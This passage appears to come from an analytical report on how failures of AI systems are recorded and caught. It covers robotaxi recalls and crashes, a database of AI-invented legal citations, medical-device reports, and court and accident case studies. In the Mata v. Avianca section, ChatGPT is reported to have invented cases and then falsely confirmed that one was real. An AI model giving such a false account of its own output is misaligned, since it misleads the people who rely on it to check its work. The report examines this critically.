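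Closed roads caused a similar problem. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis that might enter closed freeway construction zones (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). There were 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California banned the cars from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. On the same day it also recalled them for failing to stay stopped when a police officer signalled. It has no remedy for that problem yet.

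Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents or in its school-bus recall, so these incidents do not appear in the crash rates. A fleet can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children or road workers. These violations may eventually kill someone, even after years without a crash. The freeway incidents also happened on a type of road that Waymo's comparison leaves out, so a passenger had no published crash rate to rely on there.

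In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who studies trust in autonomous systems, argues that good safety data have failed to increase public trust in self-driving cars because people compare the cars with an idealised version of themselves. He gives the example of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections without working traffic lights and none of the cars crashed. News coverage concentrated on the cars that had stopped and blocked traffic.

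Slotkin is right that someone who avoids Waymo's cars on city streets for fear of a serious crash is probably making a mistake. But an average crash rate can hide the weakness that appeared during the power cut, when many cars running the same software sent requests for help at once and the remote staff couldn't keep up.

### The database of invented citations

Nobody has to report AI errors in court filings. The best-known record is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It contained 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

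The 2,334 cases include people representing themselves and lawyers with no recorded professional sanction. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, examined the 1,492 US cases in the database in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587, and only 116 of the lawyers' cases recorded a professional sanction. In 466 of them, the record didn't identify the AI tool. ChatGPT was named most often, but it may also be the tool lawyers use most, so the database can't show which tools are least reliable.

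The number of entries depends on five things multiplied together:

entries = filings made with AI × share with invented material × share someone catches × share a court writes about × share that reaches the database

Suppose people use AI to prepare 100,000 court filings in a year, and 2% of them contain invented cases. If someone catches half of those 2,000 filings, courts write about half of the ones caught, and the database includes 80% of the resulting decisions, it gains 400 entries. The next year, people prepare twice as many filings with AI, but only 1% contain invented cases. If the other rates stay the same, the database again gains 400 entries, although the tools or their users have become twice as reliable. The count could also fall because opponents had stopped checking citations, in which case more invented cases would go unnoticed.

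The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models. That is plausible, because AI use has probably grown. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. If more people are using AI and courts are catching fewer invented citations, the rate of invented citations per filing has probably fallen.

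But some of the apparent decline may disappear, because the counts for recent quarters will probably grow as older decisions are added. Between 10 October and 23 November the database grew by 150 cases, but it had only 117 from the fourth quarter, which suggests that some of the additions were older decisions. The total also varies by source. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database in early June, compared with 889 on the legal research service Lexis and 797 on another, Westlaw.

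UNC Law Library finds it "somewhat chilling" that these lists include only people who were caught, while Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Both reactions go further than the data allow, because the cases show that lawyers sometimes file invented material despite their duty to check, but not how often.

Missed precedents are almost entirely absent from the database, partly because an omission does not count as invented material. If a brief overlooks a controlling case, the judge may also find the case without learning that AI did the research, and will probably treat the omission as ordinary poor work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments, conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. As more lawyers use automatic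 citation checks, the database could shrink while these errors remain just as common.

The sources used for such checks can also contain errors. In 2023 a judge attached a fake case to a decision as evidence of what the lawyers had filed. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis initially imported the fake case's full text and linked it to other cases. Both corrected this within days, but until then someone checking the case could have found its text in a trusted database.

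### Reports about medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, when it learns that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and individual doctors and patients can choose whether to report. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, but warns that they can't be used to calculate how often a device causes harm, because many problems go unreported and nobody has to report how many times a device was used.

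Under-reporting is an old problem. In 1986 the US government's audit office estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The law has changed since, so that figure may no longer apply, but AI adds new reasons for problems to go unreported. If a program misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the patient may not be diagnosed for another year. To report the miss, someone would then have to retrieve the old scan, find out what the program had marked and recognise the miss as a device problem.

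The reports that do arrive therefore tend to concern visible faults. In a 2023 study, David Lyell and colleagues examined 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to harm a patient. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports and found that two products accounted for most of the reports. The small number of reports on the other devices does not show that they rarely fail.

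Branden Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, some several times, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest some problems could have been found before sale. But a company that monitors its product closely may recall it more often than one that doesn't.

### Performance that declines over time

A model's performance can decline gradually as patients and treatments change. In a 2017 study, Sharon Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals and followed them for nine years. All seven continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risks. A hospital that monitored only the c-statistic, which measures ranking, would have missed this, and doctors who acted on the predicted risks would have treated more and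 more people unnecessarily.

A system's output can also change suddenly. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that daily alerts from Epic's original sepsis model rose by 43% across 24 hospitals early in the Covid-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since the remaining patients were sicker. A hospital can't tell from the number of alerts alone, but that number is free to monitor, and a sudden rise is a good reason to investigate.

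Checking a random sample of current cases against the right answers reveals large declines in accuracy much sooner than small ones. Suppose a hospital's program is normally wrong 5% of the time. Each month, the hospital checks 100 random outputs and investigates if it finds ten or more errors. A false alarm would occur about once in three years. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the hospital would have a 55% chance of noticing in any one month and would take about two months on average to notice. A rise from 5% to 6% could go unnoticed for years. Checking more cases would reveal small declines sooner, but experts' time is expensive.

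### Whether doctors lose skill

Clinicians can change, just as programs can. In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. They measured how well doctors performed without the AI once they had become used to it, using the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

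| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers suggested that relying on the AI's highlights had made the doctors less attentive or less motivated when working without AI.

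Critics pointed out that the study was observational, so something else could have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The patients may also have differed. The result with AI adds to these doubts because doctors using it found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although trials have generally found that such systems increase detection. Heavier workloads or healthier patients could explain both declines, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

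The study justifies further research, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline. To test this, researchers could introduce the system at some centres and delay it at others, then compare unaided detection over the same months. If AI does cause the decline, that weakens the argument that a doctor can take over when the AI fails. Hospitals would also have to keep measuring their doctors' unaided performance, because figures from before they adopted the AI would overstate it.

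### What the three reporting systems leave out

| | Driverless cars | Medical devices | Court filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers and operators | Manufacturers, and hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | Nobody |
| What enters the record | Crashes, including many minor ones | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that someone links to the device | Invented material that a court writes about |
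| Denominator | Miles, if the company volunteers them | None | None |
| What it tends to miss | Dangerous driving that causes no crash | Wrong outputs that look normal | Missed precedents and errors nobody catches |

These differences affect how closely people can match their trust to a system's performance. A passenger in Phoenix has good grounds for relying on a Waymo car on city streets, because the record includes both crashes and miles, but that record is no reason to rely on a company that keeps its mileage private. A radiologist can learn from MAUDE that certain faults can happen, but needs validation studies and local checks to learn how often. The database of court cases gives lawyers a strong reason to look up every citation, but they can't use it to decide how much other checking a particular tool needs.

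The missing totals needed to calculate rates would often be easy to collect. NHTSA could require every robotaxi company to report its miles, which the cars already record. Makers of diagnostic software could report how many images their programs analyze.

Courts could draw 1,000 filings at random, ask who had used AI, and run every citation through a lookup tool like the free one Hicks describes. If ten of the filings contained invented cases, the true rate across all filings would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. Experienced lawyers could redo the research for a smaller sample, perhaps 50 filings, and count the precedents each one had missed.

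## Accidents and court cases in which checks failed

Counts of crashes and faulty court filings seldom show why nobody stopped the error in time. Judges and accident investigators can often find out, because they can demand logs, videos and sworn testimony. Two court cases over invented citations and two collisions with pedestrians led to unusually detailed accounts of which checks existed and what happened with each.

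### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year deadline set by the treaty that governs international flights. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline.

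Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of search engine. The judge, Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, describes how Schwartz first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and then asked for cases to support the argument. ChatGPT made them up. Several checks could have stopped them:

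1. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but read none of the cited cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years.
2. Schwartz looked for the full text of one invented case, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. He told himself that it might be unpublished or hard to access. His testimony left it unclear whether he searched before the March filing or only before a second one in April.
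3. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief without reading it. Schwartz read it but withdrew nothing.
4. The court searched too, failed to find several of the cases, and ordered LoDuca to produce them. In April he signed an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared, with excerpts from six cases that ChatGPT had invented.
5. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It responded that the case existed and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

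Schwartz's first affidavit strongly suggested that the chatbot's reassurance had misled him. Less than two weeks later, he said he had asked the question only after the court threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel held these shifting explanations against him. They make it doubtful that the chatbot's self-check deceived him, but the episode is still good evidence that the self-check was worthless. Anyone with access to either database could have disproved the answer in minutes.

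Just reading the excerpts would have exposed the problem. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death, turns into a claim by another man whom an airline had denied boarding, and breaks off without a conclusion. Its docket number and citation belong to two other cases.

A database search would not have caught every problem, however. The filing also cited real cases, but Castel found that only one of them fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other partly supported its point.

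Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca or the court questioned the cases. These outside checks had caught the problem, but the lawyers defended the filing for two months instead of acting on them.

### Withers v. City of Aberdeen

By late 2025 courts had dealt with many filings like the one in Mata, so lawyers had been warned. Yet the *Sanctions Order* of 8 June 2026 from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi deals with a dispute in which both sides cited cases that did not exist. Tom Withers, a lawyer, had sued the City of Aberdeen over legal fees. The City's filings contained four invented cases, and one of Withers's contained two. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had used AI to prepare the documents, and a local lawyer's signature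 also appeared on them.

The City's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm. In 2025 the firm had adopted a policy that required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, and most of the training courses she attended that year covered AI, but she verified nothing. Her research tool was also built for the states where the firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. When the judge, Sharion Aycock, raised this, the lawyer replied that the tool was supposed to cover the whole region. Aycock found that the lawyer had known about the limitation, a form of distribution shift that most users have no information about, and used the tool anyway.

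Her local colleague had let her add his signature to earlier filings he had not read, and he did not see these two before she filed them. On the other side, the local lawyer worked at a firm with its own AI policy and did not use AI herself. She discussed the substance of drafts with Withers's lead lawyer but did not check the citations, and she did not know that AI had produced any of the text. A policy on how a firm's own staff use AI may be little help when the draft comes from outside the firm.

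Nobody noticed that the cases were invented until the court tried to look them up. All four lawyers learned of it from the court's order in December 2025. The court removed them from the case, fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each, and barred the two lead lawyers from appearing before it for two years. It also cancelled the trial planned for March 2026, so both clients lost time and had to find new lawyers.

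The City's lawyer pointed out that her legal arguments were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting another judge who had called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck". That seems right, because a correct conclusion doesn't show that anyone checked it. Being caught did not reliably change lawyers' behaviour. Withers's lead lawyer apologised to the court in January 2026, but in March she filed two documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

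EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* describes a similar failure at the law firm Butler Snow in Johnson v. Dunn. The firm had required written approval and independent verification since June 2023, but a partner used ChatGPT to generate citations and did not verify them. As at the Texas firm, the policy left the check to the person who skipped it. A firm could instead have a second person run every citation through a database before filing and keep the results, so that a missing check would be visible.

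### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software registered.

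| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Kept going |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle, either still or moving along the next lane | Kept going |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first still, then moving along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, still and partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
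| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Recognised an emergency but held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow gradually |

The radar detected her when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But the software misinterpreted the sensor data. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its test drivers to expect them.

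The car had two ways to brake in an emergency, and Uber had restricted both. Uber's software waited one second after detecting an emergency that required hard braking, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision by then, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. If the car had braked at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, starting 0.3 seconds after it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 27 mph instead of 39.

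The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed down considerably. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's system switched on.

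The only remaining check was the human supervisor, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. When the software detected the emergency, it held back the brakes without alerting her, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

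Uber also checked its supervisors. It banned phones and filmed the driver's seat, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed those of the supervisor in the crash. Even these infrequent reviews had caught 18 supervisors breaking the phone rule in less than a year, so Uber had reason to know the ban was not working. A few months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

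The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The supervisor was plainly at fault, but this ranking gives too little weight to Uber's design, which relied mainly on her to brake in an emergency. She had completed the same route 73 times, and the NTSB noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails.

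### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi set off from a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian crossing against the signal passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the robotaxi's actions from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi had calculated paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi stopped tracking her reliably. It could still have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but it sent the braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

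The car's collision detector then registered a side impact, although a front wheel had run over her and she was lying under the car. The detector relied on the car's tracking of objects just before impact, when she was so close that the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. After stopping for about a twentieth of a second, the car started its safe-stop routine, which was designed to move it out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

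Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. The car stopped because her body resisted its movement and made a wheel spin, which a monitor registered as a fault. Without that fault, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The monitor could not detect a person, but it helped because it measured the wheel and did not depend on the car's mistaken interpretation of the scene.

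Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian near the point of impact and then lost her. The engineering consultancy Exponent acknowledged in one of the two reports that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate. Exponent found no hardware or software fault but, as in Tempe, the design could not handle the situation.

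### How Cruise lost its permit

The other report, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers what the company told regulators. According to the copy Cruise (2024) filed with one regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and wait for questions. They did not mention the dragging themselves, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

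California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video, and that another agency had told it about the dragging. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the department had seen. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting and discussed the dragging openly with the city's police and fire departments, which is evidence against a plan to hide it from every official. But Cruise gave journalists a clip that ended just before its car hit the pedestrian, and its leaders were preoccupied with showing that the Nissan had caused the accident.

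Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and did not interview the regulators, so the account of Cruise's intentions in its report deserves some caution. Smith (2024) adds that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out those at General Motors.

The suspension matters beyond Cruise because regulators of driverless cars depend heavily on what companies report. Bryson's argument for accountability depends on the public quickly learning what a car perceived and did. Cruise had the logs and videos but did not give the safety regulator a clear account. If companies had to hand over the complete recording after any serious injury, regulators would depend less on how companies chose to present it.

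### Where the checks broke down

| Case | Check based on the system's own information | Human check | Separate source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata | ChatGPT confirmed a case it had invented | A colleague signed without reading the cases | A database search found nothing, and the lawyer explained this away |
| Withers | None described | Four lawyers' signatures and two firms' AI policies | Nobody consulted a database before filing |
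| Uber | The emergency check used the same changing classifications | The supervisor was watching a show | Volvo's emergency braking was off |
| Cruise | The collision detector used the same faulty tracking | Remote staff connected too late | A wheel-slip monitor stopped the car after 20 feet |

The checks in the first column had correlated errors because each relied on information that was already wrong. Running them more often would not have helped. A separate source was available in all four cases, but people had to make a decision depend on it. Schwartz's failed search should have kept *Varghese* out of every filing until he had the full text, but nothing forced him to leave it out. Volvo's braking system could act only if Uber left it on.

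The human checks had a different weakness, in that somebody was responsible for each one but nobody made sure it was done. Uber came closest to making sure, since it had the recordings and only needed to watch a random sample regularly. The law firms had no comparable record of whether a lawyer had looked up a case.

### What selected failures cannot show

These cases became known because someone died or was badly hurt, or because a judge could not find a citation. When a check works, such as when a lawyer deletes a fake case from a draft or a car brakes in time, usually nobody writes a report. We therefore can't tell from case studies how often checks fail.

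Johnson v. Dunn and Withers show that a written verification policy can fail, but a firm would be wrong to abandon its policy because of them. Suppose 1,000 law firms use AI and half of them adopt a policy. Each year, one in ten firms without a policy files an invented case, and adopting a policy cuts that rate by four-fifths. Courts would then sanction 50 firms without a policy and ten with one. Someone who read only the ten orders would conclude that policies don't work, because the 40 failures they prevented would not appear in any court order.

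Investigations also make trade-offs hard to judge. Unnecessary hard braking can cause crashes, even if Uber's decision to delay braking looks indefensible after a death. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, and false alarms may have contributed to some of these collisions. The investigation of one fatal crash can't show how many others the delay prevented. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

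To find out how well checks work, organisations would have to record when they succeed as well as when they fail. A law firm could log every citation that its reviewers reject, and a robotaxi company could log every emergency stop and have someone review whether it was necessary. Both would still need to examine a random sample of the filings and trips in which the checks found no problem.
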